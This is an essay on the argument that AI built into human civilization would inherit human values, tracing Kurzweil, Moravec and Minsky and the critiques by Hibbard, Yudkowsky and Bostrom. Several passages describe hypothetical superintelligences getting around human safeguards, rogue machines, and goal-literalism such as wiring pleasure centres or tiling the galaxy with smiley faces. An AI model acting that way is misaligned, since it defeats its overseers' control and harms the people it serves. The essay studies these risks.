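# The argument that AI woven into human civilization would inherit human values

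## What the argument claims, and its forerunners before 2000

The integration argument responds to the fear that artificial intelligence will turn against the people who made it. Its defenders hold that many makers will develop superintelligent machines in many small steps, and that people will build them into their businesses, their homes and eventually their own bodies. They conclude that machines developed inside human civilization in this way will carry human values. They also argue that no technical barrier could contain an intelligence greater than its builders', so safety depends mainly on open development, widely distributed power and the health of society's own values.

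The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its best-known form in 2005. He is a singularitarian, someone who expects machine intelligence to transform civilization soon and wants to bring this about or shape it. The argument has no settled name, and "integration argument" is a convenient label.

### Terms

Kurzweil uses "strong AI" to mean machine intelligence that matches and then exceeds the human range. Philosophers also use the term for a separate claim about machine consciousness. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It could take days or decades, and could happen inside one project or across many. The integration argument depends on a takeoff slow and widespread enough for society to absorb each step.

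"Singularity" has several meanings. In *The Singularity*, a talk he gave shortly after 1999, Kurzweil used the word for a period of technological change so rapid that it looks like "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He expected it a little before the middle of the 21st century. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend or value.

A machine has values, in the sense used here, if stable preferences guide its choices. It ranks some outcomes above others, does so across many situations, and acts accordingly. Knowing what people prefer is different. An example in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999) shows the difference, although he had another purpose for it. He imagined asking a household robot why there are candles on the table. The robot consults its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and replies that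 its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner.

The first half of that reply shows knowledge about a person, which a con man could also have, and only the second half expresses a value. In Moravec's design the two come from different pieces of software. A simulator models people's goals, beliefs, feelings and preferences. Separate "conditioning modules" produce the positive and negative signals that lead the robot to favour one action over another, in circumstances that somebody has to define beforehand. A better simulator would help the robot understand its owner without making it any keener to please him. Philosophers later generalized this distinction into the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

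### Four routes from people to machines

Writers who expect machines to take on human values have had in mind at least four ways this could happen, often without distinguishing them. It helps to separate them because any one could fail even if another worked.

One route is the market, where customers buy the machines whose behaviour they like and the others disappear. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, quotes Moravec's forecast that "antisocial software would sell poorly" in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Such selection surely shapes products, but customers see only what a machine does, and two machines with quite different preferences may behave alike while customers are watching. Customers also reward what suits them, which may be bad for somebody else. Moravec saw this second problem, and in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) he wanted laws inside robot companies to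 limit the powers they could sell to people.

If people merged with AI by putting computing machinery into their own brains, they would not need to hand their values over to it, because the resulting intelligence would start out as a person with a person's values. Kurzweil relied on this route more than on any other. But in his talk he expected implants to multiply the brain's hundred trillion connections by a million, while innate biological intelligence stayed fixed. Only about one connection in a million would then be biological, and it is far from obvious that the person's old preferences would still steer the whole.

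People might also raise machines much as they raise children. Moravec expected the robots of the 2010s to learn from a spoken "good!" or "bad!", which he compared to training circus animals. Kurzweil thought that a human-level machine would need an education too, but that it could get through twenty years of schooling in a few weeks or days and then share the results with other machines. A bad upbringing would therefore spread as easily as a good one. Parents also work with dispositions their child has inherited, whereas a machine would start with whatever its builders supplied.

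The remaining route is through human records. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by the second decade of the twenty-first century computers would be reading and understanding documents on their own, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. He presented this as a way for machines to gain knowledge. The claim that they would also acquire human values this way became prominent only in the 2020s, after companies had begun to train AI systems on vast quantities of human text.

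Each of the sections that follow tests one or more of these routes.

### Moravec's mind children

The later argument draws on Moravec's image of intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that human beings inherit both genes and culture, a growing stock of information that people keep in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture has so far needed human bodies to carry it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will no longer be needed.

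The heirs Moravec described in 1988 inherit culture, above all knowledge and the means of adding to it. He promised much less about their character. The intelligent robot would think and act as a human, he wrote, "however inhuman it may be in physical or mental detail". In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, he expected robots to make more and more decisions for themselves and so develop "a volition and purposes of their own".

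He also did not promise that humanity would survive. He described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he did not mean this as a warning. But in a passage that appears on the course page for Brown University's *CS009*, he suggested that the coming revolution might free human minds along with human culture. Geraci explains that this would involve copying a mind out of its brain and into a machine.

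Moravec's 1994 essay describes in detail how superhuman machines might stay on good terms with people, and little of his account depends on the machines inheriting human values. He expected four generations of robots, about a decade each, ending with human-level reasoning in the 2030s. By around 2050 fully automated companies would do the work, and taxes on them would pay for what he called the long, comfortable retirement of the original human race. Only companies that offered something people wanted would earn enough to survive, and humans would keep the vote.

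Moravec's main safeguard, however, was engineering. Reasoning modules would plan a company's actions, while much simpler modules would determine which outcomes counted as desirable, and voters could dictate the contents of the simpler ones. Moravec had in mind an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that bind robots to protect and obey people, or perhaps the entire body of corporate law. Companies with such a constitution would have no desire to cheat, though he expected them to find creative interpretations of the rules, which people would have to correct over a period of tuning. He also allowed that accident or malice might produce a rogue machine with superhuman intelligence and "unpleasant goals". To guard against this, he proposed clauses that would make law-abiding companies suppress outlaws together, and anti-trust rules that would split overgrown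 companies into competitors. The anti-trust rules resemble the later case for decentralization, but Moravec thought diversity would need rules to maintain it.

All of this holds only on and near Earth. In Moravec's scheme, people who want to grow beyond human limits must give up their legal standing as humans and leave the planet. In space they join companies whose parent firms have failed, and he calls both groups "Exes". The former humans have no built-in laws, while the former companies still have theirs, but these lose importance as the companies redesign themselves without human voters to direct the changes.

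Moravec still thought that most Exes would behave decently. He argued that beings that live indefinitely and can remember billions of others will value a reputation for honesty, because trustworthy partners get more exchanges and joint ventures than cheats do. That is a good reason to expect honesty among parties who have something to offer one another, but it gives much less protection to anyone with nothing to trade. In Moravec's own picture, an entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and he suspected that this might be the routine fate of humans who wait too long before leaving Earth.

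By the end of the decade Moravec was using stronger language about values. *Robots* (1999), a notice of his book *Robot* in the magazine The Futurist, quotes him as writing that intelligent machines will "learn our skills, and share our goals and values". It also reports his musing that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or as pets. The two ideas are compatible, so shared values would not guarantee safety. Human values include the ones by which people treat less intelligent animals, and machines that had inherited them might apply them to us. In 1995 a Wired journalist had summarized Moravec's forecast, in a passage kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, as saying that if people write the laws properly, they can look forward, "at least for a while", to comfort, health and plenty.

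Geraci offers a possible reason why the heirs' character got so little scrutiny. He reads Moravec's and Kurzweil's books as versions of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and the faithful receive new bodies. The books he studied treat the move from biological to mechanical life as inevitable and morally good. A writer who already believes the outcome will be good has less reason to ask what the heirs will want. Geraci leaves aside whether the forecasts are correct, and his reading doesn't settle it.

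### Minsky's open question

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up the question in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), starting from the limits of the human body and brain. Human life span seems to stop near 115 years, however good the medicine. People also learn slowly. Minsky cited Thomas Landauer's review of memory experiments, in which nobody took in and retained more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, a person who learned for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would retain about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. Minsky proposed replacing parts of the body, and then of the brain, until people had made themselves into machines.

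He saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace us, because he rejected the division into "us" and "them". He adopted Moravec's phrase and closed by answering the question in his title. Robots will inherit the earth, he wrote, "but they will be our children". This promise includes the survival of persons through replacement, but not of the species in its present form.

Minsky is much less definite about what the children would inherit. He wanted the long work of evolution not to end in "meaningless waste", which suggests that he cared more about minds continuing and growing than about any particular set of values. He thought no popular ethical system, religious or humanist, had been able to face even the challenges that already existed. He asked what mind children should know, how many of them people should make, and who should decide their attributes, but he didn't answer these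 questions. If he was right about ethics, people who hope to pass on their values would first have to decide which values those should be.

### Kurzweil in 1999

In his book, Kurzweil shared Moravec's confidence in exponential growth and gave a similar timetable, but he did not accept that humanity would hand over to successors. He argued that automation keeps adding rungs to the top of the skill ladder, and that at some point no amount of education will let an unaided human reach them. The only way for people to keep up, he wrote, is "for the species to merge with its technology". He forecast that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers, and that machine intelligences derived from models of the human mind would claim to be human.

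Whether this counts as survival depends on what "human" means, as Kurzweil knew. He opened the book by predicting that humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet by the end of the twenty-first century, then immediately took it back, because the truth of the statement "depends on how we define human". In his 2099, some people still refuse implants, but they can no longer take a meaningful part in conversation with those who accept them.

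In 1999 he was more cautious about values than his later reputation would suggest. He expected machines to inherit knowledge from human records and at least part of their design from the human brain. He thought that at a comparable level of complexity they would necessarily have goals with implicit values and emotions, but "not necessarily the same values and emotions that humans exhibit".

Kurzweil also acknowledged the danger. He quoted at length from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, including a passage on how humanity might drift into depending on machines so heavily that it would have no practical choice but to accept their decisions. In one of the book's dialogues with an imaginary reader, Kurzweil concedes that the dependence already exists, though the machine intelligence does not. He replies that people cannot stop technology but can still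 shape its direction. He says he believes the gains justify the risk, but that he cannot easily demonstrate it. He answers "Yeah, basically" when the reader asks whether we are then to risk the survival of the human race for what he has described as a spiritual quest.

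## Kurzweil's reply to fears of AI, 2000 to 2005

In September 1998 Kurzweil ran into Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in a bar at Lake Tahoe. Kurzweil had given Joy an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He had just debated machine consciousness with the philosopher John Searle and tried to interest Joy in the subject, but Joy was worried about the technologies the book forecast. Joy asked friends in science and industry whether the forecasts were credible, and was dismayed to learn how close some were to coming true. In April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a cover story in the magazine Wired, warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of atoms) might make human beings an endangered species. That autumn, Dixon (2000) told newspaper readers in *Manifest Technology* that Joy was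 challenging technologists to consider the moral issues of their work.

### Joy's warning and the replies to it

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", or giving up research that is too dangerous. Kurzweil first took him to mean giving up whole fields, such as nanotechnology, but Joy later told him by email that he had only ever wanted to limit the technologies that are too dangerous.

Some replies were scornful. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on future technologies. Kurzweil was friendlier, since he shared most of Joy's fears and often defended them against sceptics. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), his rebuttal of the Wired article, he objected mainly to Joy's remedy. He argued that nobody can cancel nanotechnology, because it results from a long trend toward smaller devices and many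 projects with different goals contribute to it. He thought a ban on whole fields would drive the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave terrorists with "a monopoly on deadly expertise". He also thought that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations, and repeated the point in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*.

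Kurzweil did accept narrower limits, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. He also liked a design called the broadcast architecture, in which a tiny machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. If the machines start to multiply out of control, the server's operators can stop sending them.

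Kurzweil relied on defence for everything else. He pointed out that computer viruses had once seemed likely to destroy the networks they infected, but programmers had kept them down to a nuisance. In The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he says that defensive technologies "will grow along with the dangers". But he also calls the situation a race, and defences that grow may still not be ready in time.

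The futurist Jamais Cascio had debated Joy in April 2000. As Cascio remembered it, Joy wanted a top-down international regime for AI and nanotechnology and drew explicit parallels with nuclear weapons. Cascio proposed openness instead and developed the idea in *Open the Future* (2004). He argued that restrictions would keep dangerous technology from the many people who might help with defence, without stopping those who mean harm. If anyone can read the plans, millions of people can search them for flaws, as programmers do with open-source software. Cascio said that open developers do a "demonstrably better job" of making software hard to attack, though he offered no figures.

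He also had a political reason for openness. He thought efforts to control powerful technologies push them into the hands of secretive agencies, political movements and global corporations, which seldom act in the interest of everyone else. People cannot object to what these organizations are building if they cannot see it. His examples of such organizations were the US National Security Agency, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the company Monsanto.

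Cascio illustrated the defensive side with the American system of air-quality monitors, which the government was upgrading in 2003 to detect some germs that terrorists might release. He imagined sending the readings to millions of home computers, which would confirm a threat faster than a few overloaded supercomputers, and letting any biologist download the data and work on a countermeasure. The extra computers would speed up detection but do less for treatment. A programmer can fix a software flaw and send the fix to everyone within hours, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and deliver. Openness is therefore a weaker defence when an attack spreads faster than the fix.

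Cascio also differed from Kurzweil on what would drive a singularity and how well society would keep up with it. He thought the need for power, rather than technology itself, made a singularity inevitable, because no nation would risk falling behind its rivals. He also observed that tools change faster than culture, and expected the gap to widen as a singularity approached, until society had to start each adaptation before finishing the last. That would make it hard for society to absorb machine intelligence one step at a time and shape each step, as the integration argument requires.

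Both men were writing about what people might do with dangerous technology, and neither explained what an intelligent machine might want. In 2000 Kurzweil did ask who could say that robots more intelligent than people would "remain reliably friendly to mere humans", but the rest of his essay was about pathogens, nanotechnology and computer viruses. He repeated the question almost word for word in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and this time he attempted an answer.

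### The argument in *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil replies in two short passages, four pages apart, in the book's chapter on dangers. He considers unfriendly AI a greater threat to human survival than even nanobots, his microscopic robots, that copy themselves without limit. He calls proposals such as the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's for "Friendly AI", designed to stay friendly to people even as it rewrites itself, useful for discussion. But he thinks that no strategy available when he wrote could make absolutely sure that future AI would embody human ethics.

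He calls his own argument subtle and does not set it out in steps. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Technology advances through many small steps, and in an open market each step has to win acceptance from the people who would use it.
2. Strong AI is emerging from many separate efforts.
3. People will build it deep into the infrastructure of their civilization.
4. They will also put it into their bodies and brains.
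5. At that point strong AI will no longer be something separate from people, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

The list combines two arguments. One is that the open market and the large number of makers give people repeated chances to shape machines that remain separate from them. The other is that implants will remove the separation. Kurzweil's claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us depends on the implants, since the software that runs a power grid does not become us just because we need the electricity.

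He supports the premises elsewhere in the book. He says the transformation will come from hundreds of small steps, "each benign in itself". AI had already spread through industry by 2005 without attracting much notice. He compares people who ask what became of it to travellers in a rain forest who wonder where all the species are. Doctors already used implants to treat disabilities and disease. He expects medical nanobots to follow and later to connect with neurons, first to help the senses and memory and then thinking.

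Kurzweil also argues that human-level AI would not rapidly improve itself at first. A hundred people from a shopping mall, he suggests, would not get far if asked to improve human intelligence, even if they could think faster and remember more. A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training might succeed. A machine that could pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation as well as an average educated person, would be more like the shoppers and would need time to acquire the experts' skills. He expects a machine to pass the test around 2029 and the enormous expansion of intelligence to come in the mid-2040s, about fifteen years later. He accepts the logic of runaway self-improvement and disagrees only about how soon it would start. His argument is therefore a reason to expect a delay, but it gives no reason to think that society will still be choosing which steps to accept once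 the machines are doing the engineering.

Kurzweil concludes that an open free-market system is the most constructive environment for technology to embody widely shared human values. He thinks secret government programmes, and the underground development that would accompany them, would make the dangerous uses dominant. He says there can be no absolute protection against strong AI. At the end of the chapter he lists measures against the other dangers, such as funding for antiviral medicine, monitoring for unknown pathogens and occasional moratoriums on research, but says they will not be enough for AI that has gone wrong. He also argues that no purely technical strategy will work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one.

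The remaining option is to make future machines more likely to share "our values of liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity". Kurzweil says the best way to do this is to foster those values in society, now and in the future.

Kurzweil admits that this strategy is weak. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes. He calls it "certainly not foolproof" and recommends it only as the main means people have today. He also doesn't claim that it will work indefinitely. During what he calls the transbiological phase, when machine and biological intelligence are closely joined, he says the values of the creators will govern how people use their new powers. For the postbiological era that follows, he says only that "it is to be hoped" that human values will remain influential, and a few lines later he adds that people do not seem to agree on what those values should be. He does not,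 then, offer the sentence about AI being us as a promise of safety.

### Viruses and the Internet as evidence

Kurzweil had no strong AI to observe in 2005, so he argued by analogy, and his favourite example was computer viruses. In 2000 he had estimated that the damage they do is much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks, but he did not say how he reached that figure. In 2005 he added that the people defending against viruses had succeeded in an industry with no regulation and hardly any certification of its practitioners. He thought the fact that viruses rarely kill anyone strengthened his case, because society would respond far more vigorously to something lethal, and most people who write viruses would not release them if they expected deaths.

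The analogy supports his claim about defence only as long as the defenders are cleverer than what they are defending against. A computer virus cannot reason about the antivirus program. Kurzweil himself says that the broadcast architecture, a safeguard for nanotechnology, could not contain strong AI, because it works only on unintelligent nanobots and intelligent entities would easily overcome it. The same goes for antivirus software. His remark about the people who write viruses also depends on their reluctance to kill, and he still has to show that an AI would share it.

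The Internet is Kurzweil's model of a safe distributed technology. Nobody had seriously disrupted it by 2005, and when one of its hubs fails, traffic takes another route. He contrasts it with power plants, pipelines and cities, which an attack or accident can knock out at a single point. But a system's resilience has no bearing on what it is used for, since the Internet carries viruses as reliably as the patches against them. If AI spread through such a network and then turned harmful, the network's resilience would make the AI harder to shut down.

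Kurzweil has a better argument about liberty. He credits decentralized communication with much of the growth in the number of democracies, from about twenty after the Second World War to more than a hundred. He also says that fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers did more to defeat the attempted Soviet coup of 1991 than Boris Yeltsin did by standing on a tank. Historians might dispute how much the machines mattered. Even if he is right, the people using the fax machines already loved liberty, and the machines had no preferences about the outcome. The evidence suggests that spreading a tool widely helps people act on the values they already have. Kurzweil needs a further argument to extend this to tools that have values of their own.

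### What market acceptance selects for

As Moravec had seen, customers reward products that suit them. Sometimes they care about a product's character, as with a household robot that must not frighten children, and then they reward something like good values. But a company that buys software to beat its competitors rewards software for doing that. Kurzweil himself says that a more intelligent process will outcompete a less intelligent one, so he expects competition to select for intelligence, but he does not explain why it would also select for tolerance.

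Acceptance is also weak evidence of people's values unless they are free to refuse, and Kurzweil argues against relinquishment on the grounds that they are not. If turning down the next technology is economic suicide, a firm that adopts it may only be trying to survive. And when every small step looks benign, nobody has a reason to stop at any particular one, and the market never gives people a choice about where the steps are leading.

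Markets also work by trial and error, since sellers find out what is wrong with products after selling them. Kurzweil writes in the same chapter that people cannot rely on trial and error when human survival is at stake. In the paragraph before he recommends the market, he reports Yudkowsky's warning that designers have to get self-improving AI right the first time, because nobody can recall it afterwards. He doesn't explain how market acceptance could meet that standard.

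Kurzweil claims only that an open market is a more constructive environment than the available alternatives, such as secret programmes. A product on open sale faces customers, competitors, journalists and courts, while a secret weapons laboratory answers to very few people. This is a good reason to prefer the market for faults that show up early and do limited damage, but neither customers nor officials would catch a machine that behaved well only while it needed approval.

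It is also uncertain whether machines from many makers would stay separate. Kurzweil prints an exchange in which Bill Gates says that computers, unlike people, can merge, so that a million of them become one bigger computer. Kurzweil agrees, and adds that they could remain individuals if they wished, or do both at once. But if separate machines can combine whenever they choose, their varied origins give people no lasting protection.

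Building AI into everything also makes a failure more harmful. In one of the book's imagined dialogues, Kurzweil proposes protecting the planet with a kind of immune system of nanobots spread throughout the living world. Charles Darwin, one of the speakers, points out that malicious nanobots would spread the same way before attacking. Kurzweil replies that his nanobots would be programmed to protect people. When Darwin observes that somebody could modify the software, Kurzweil concedes that "we'll have to be careful about that". This defence would be thoroughly part of civilization, but it would be safe only while its programming stayed intact.

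### If strong AI comes before the merger

Kurzweil's strongest claim, that AI will be us, requires people to merge with machines before any separate machine becomes powerful enough to do without people. His dates put the merger first, but only just. He expects nanotechnology to mature around 2025, people to routinely have nanobots in their blood that improve their thinking during the 2020s, and strong AI to arrive around 2029. As of 2026 nobody has such nanobots. If strong AI arrived on his schedule anyway, people's brains would still be entirely biological apart from the occasional medical implant. The merger might still happen in the fifteen years he allows before the great expansion, provided that machines are kept under control by some other means during those years.

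He also expects some strong AI to exist outside people. The book describes three ways a machine might come to have emotional and spiritual experiences. Engineers might work out how the brain functions and build a new system on the same principles, they might copy a particular person's mind into a machine, or people might gradually replace their own biology. Only the copied or altered people would start with a person's values. Kurzweil finds the gradual path the most compelling, but he does not suggest it would prevent anyone from building a new system.

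For new systems, Kurzweil falls back on the argument that if engineers copy the brain's patterns, the result should have human emotions and aspirations as well as human intelligence. This would be some protection, depending on how much of the brain they copy. An engineer who wants a better pattern recognizer has a commercial reason to imitate the parts of the brain that recognize patterns, but much less reason to imitate the parts that make people feel guilty. A full copy would also include human cruelty and ambition.

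Kurzweil's use of the word "us" is also a problem. He counts as human any machine intelligence that derives from human civilization, and he says that being human means belonging to a civilization that seeks to extend its boundaries. By that definition, strong AI will be human even if nobody ever has an implant, and no matter what the AI wants. The claim that AI will be us is then true by definition and gives no reason to expect AI to have any particular values. To give such a reason, Kurzweil has to mean "us" in the ordinary sense, as particular people who continue to exist and to care about what they cared about before. In that sense, whether AI will be us depends on the merger happening in time.

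### Why planted values would last

Kurzweil rejects technical safeguards because he holds that a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. But the values he wants society to foster also come from the lesser intelligence. If his principle applies to values, his own strategy fails along with the technical ones. If it applies only to barriers, designers may still be able to build machines with the right values, and he has not shown that technical strategies are hopeless.

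The second reading is more plausible. A prisoner who is cleverer than the guards will probably escape, because he wants to get out. But a parent who loves a child would use extra intelligence to look after the child better, not to escape from the love. Similarly, a machine that already had humane values would have no motive to get rid of them. That doesn't help people give a machine such values in the first place, and a machine that rewrites itself might still lose them by accident.

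Kurzweil could reply that nobody plants values in a merger. A person who grows more intelligent is not bound by an earlier self, and has ordinary reasons for keeping old commitments. In another of the dialogues, a woman living in 2104 says that she can change her appearance and personality in an instant, but that her "true core changes only gradually". This is a fair picture of how people keep their values as they grow up. But gradual changes can add up to a very large one, and Kurzweil asks whether people will still connect their consciousness with the biological part of their minds in the 2040s, when the machine part will dwarf it. When he says that he can only hope for the postbiological era, he seems to accept that such continuity might not preserve values indefinitely.

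### Hibbard's review

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised several of these problems within weeks of the book's publication. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) called it a good book that failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI. He was puzzled that Kurzweil's section on dangers described disasters involving engineered germs and nanobots at length but left out AI.

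When Kurzweil wrote that AI would be us, Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" He thought it would be the rich and powerful at first, and others only with their permission. Without regulation, AI would extend existing military and economic competition until some people were further above others in intelligence than people now are above their pets. He expected people to keep their competitive instincts and to respect some people less than others, much as they now respect pets less than each other. Kurzweil provides some evidence for this in his own book, where he notes that laws against cruelty give more protection to more intelligent animals, and that people have a blind spot about the suffering of animals on factory farms.

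Kurzweil had heard the worry about the rich before. He replied that information technology is expensive and works badly at first, but is almost free by the time it works well. His example was the mobile phone, which had been a sign of wealth a decade earlier and had since reached farming regions in China. He estimated that the delay between expensive early versions and general use was about ten years, and expected it to fall to two or three years within two decades. The price of AIDS drugs had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to around a hundred in poor countries. He called the delay in that case tragic, because millions of people had died while rich countries failed to share the drugs.

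The trend toward cheaper technology weakens Hibbard's prediction of a permanent elite, but the remaining delay before others can afford it may still matter a great deal. Kurzweil expects the machine part of people's intelligence to at least double every year. At exactly that rate, someone two or three years behind has a quarter or an eighth of the power of those in front, and stays that far behind for as long as everyone keeps doubling. Early owners might also use their lead to write the rules. Kurzweil comes close to saying so when he predicts that supporters of enhancement will win the public debate because people with enhanced intelligence will be "far better debaters". He says this to reassure readers that the technology will spread, but it also implies that people who don't want it will have little influence.

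Free access to AI also would not by itself give users control over it. Kurzweil says that enhanced intelligence will be no more a luxury for the rich than search engines are. Anyone can use a search engine for free, but few users have a say in how it ranks results. A free AI could still follow the values of the company that built it.

Hibbard also compared AI with nuclear weapons. They too are "built and controlled by 'us'", so by Kurzweil's reasoning they must reflect our values and need no regulation. The objection is logically good because it shows that human origin and control are not enough to support that conclusion. Kurzweil could correctly answer that nuclear weapons do not become part of anybody's brain, but his case would again rest on the merger. He could also question whether nuclear weapons show that government control works. His book mentions President Kennedy's reported estimate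 that the Cuban missile crisis had a 33 to 50 percent chance of ending in all-out war.

A dialogue in the book suggests that the two men were closer on this than the review implies. A character called Molly says the prospect of warring nanobots makes her feel helpless, and Kurzweil asks how much influence she has over the world's nuclear weapons. She answers that she at least has a vote. He replies that there is no reason for that to change, and that protection against nanobots will be one of the great political issues of the 2020s and 2030s. So he expects voters to decide how to handle nanotechnology, which is roughly what Hibbard asked for with AI.

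Hibbard's third comparison used Kurzweil's own argument about the 1918 influenza virus against him. The US government had put the full genome of the virus, which killed 50 million people, into a public database. On 17 October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy, the supposed opponents of 2000, responded together in the New York Times with *A recipe for destruction*. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication "extremely foolish" and described the genome as the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They argued that it was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb because nobody needs plutonium to make a virus. Hibbard had already used the nuclear comparison in *RE* (2005), a message he sent to a mailing list on 4 October, and he added influenza to the later version of his review. He asked, in effect, why Kurzweil wanted secrecy for a virus but an open market for something more dangerous.

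Hibbard overstated the contradiction when he wrote that, for viruses, Kurzweil and Joy preferred secretive government programmes. They asked for agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications, and for an international discussion of the roles of governments, scientists and industry. They suggested publishing particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain why the virus was so deadly, and sharing the complete genome only with scientists who gave security assurances. They also wanted a new "Manhattan Project" to develop defences. These proposals fit the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil had supported since 2000, but not Cascio's view that people are safest when everyone can read the plans.

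Hibbard's question still needs an answer because Kurzweil proposes no fine-grained relinquishment for strong AI. He never says which designs, if any, AI researchers should keep to themselves. He gives up on restrictions because, he argues, nothing can contain a superior intelligence once it exists. That is a reason to doubt containment, but it has no bearing on whether people should publish instructions for building such an intelligence. He does worry that restrictions would drive AI underground, but he could say the same about the influenza genome, which he thinks is worth restricting.

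In the most constructive part of the review, Hibbard answered the claim that technical strategies cannot work. He said it is false if designers build machines "to not want to circumvent protective measures". He accepted that some people would ignore regulation and build machines with other values, and he wanted society to put resources into complying AIs that could find and eliminate those machines. This resembles Kurzweil's plan for nanotechnology, in which good nanobots fight bad ones. Hibbard thought his plan would be very difficult but necessary, and Kurzweil thought the same of defences against germs and nanobots.

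The plan requires complying machines at least as capable as the ones they hunt, and a government that wrote the regulations could make the machines comply with whatever it liked. The plan also depends on whether anyone knows how to give a machine lasting goals. Kurzweil's defence against nanobots has the same gap. He says that strong AI will be smart enough to help people keep ahead of destructive nanotechnology. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine breaker whom Kurzweil brings into the dialogue to object, adds "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil replies only "Indeed."

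## The objection that intelligence does not bring human values, 2001 to 2015

Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on how to make AI friendly to humans before Kurzweil's book appeared. He led the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he argued that a machine will have human values only if it is designed to have them. By June 2006 he had dropped the book's plans for designing such a machine, and in an email he called the book "a legitimate example of what not to do". He kept the argument about design, however, and repeated it in a chapter on AI and global risk that he was drafting at the time and published in 2008.

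### Values as part of a design

The objection starts from evolution. People love their children, resent cheats and get bored because ancestors with those dispositions left more descendants, and each disposition depends on machinery in the brain. A computer program has no such ancestors, so there is no reason to expect it to be kind unless its makers supply the machinery or set up a process that reliably produces it. There is no reason to expect spite either, so a robot that rebels out of resentment makes as little sense as one that is grateful to its inventor.

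Yudkowsky illustrated the mistake with old science fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the passage in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The artist probably never asked whether a giant bug would find the woman attractive, and treated her attractiveness as a fact about her when it depends on who is looking. A humane person can make the same mistake by assuming that any clever being would see the value of tolerance or the love of knowledge. Bostrom adds that an alien would at least have evolved, and so might well care about food, injury or its offspring, while an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

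Yudkowsky also holds that human value is complex and fragile. He calls it complex because people care about many things, which no short formula covers, and fragile because leaving out one of them can ruin the rest. He used boredom as an example in a 2009 essay. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives examples of machines that follow the literal wording of a goal and ignore everything a human listener would have taken for granted. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel repeats them in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). A machine whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. If the goal forbids it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A machine whose goal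 is to make people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres.

Kurzweil's list of values to foster, from liberty to respect for knowledge, is also a short summary. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers warns that we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful system values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence. Machines that did science and tolerated one another's differences might satisfy every item on Kurzweil's list even if no humans were alive.

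A fair objection to the fragility claim is that people get by with incomplete values. Cultures disagree about a great deal, and most are still tolerable places to live. But even people who disagree bitterly share most of the values Yudkowsky worries about losing, and someone with a serious gap in his values usually has neighbours who can stop him. The claim is therefore much more alarming for one very powerful machine than for many weak ones.

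### Learning to recognize happiness

Yudkowsky's chapter took one of its examples from Hibbard, who later criticized Kurzweil for ignoring the dangers of AI. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed a way to make machines love people. He rejected Asimov's laws because laws are ambiguous, and he disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to give machines emotions, by which he meant the signals that reward some behaviour and discourage the rest as a machine learns.

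Under his plan, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever a machine had just done and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions in the same way.

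Hibbard anticipated some of the problems. He warned that the deaths of unhappy people might help a machine maximize average happiness, and his model was a mother who values each of her children. He also thought giving machines any interests of their own would be very dangerous.

Yudkowsky replied with a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. He then asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If so, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

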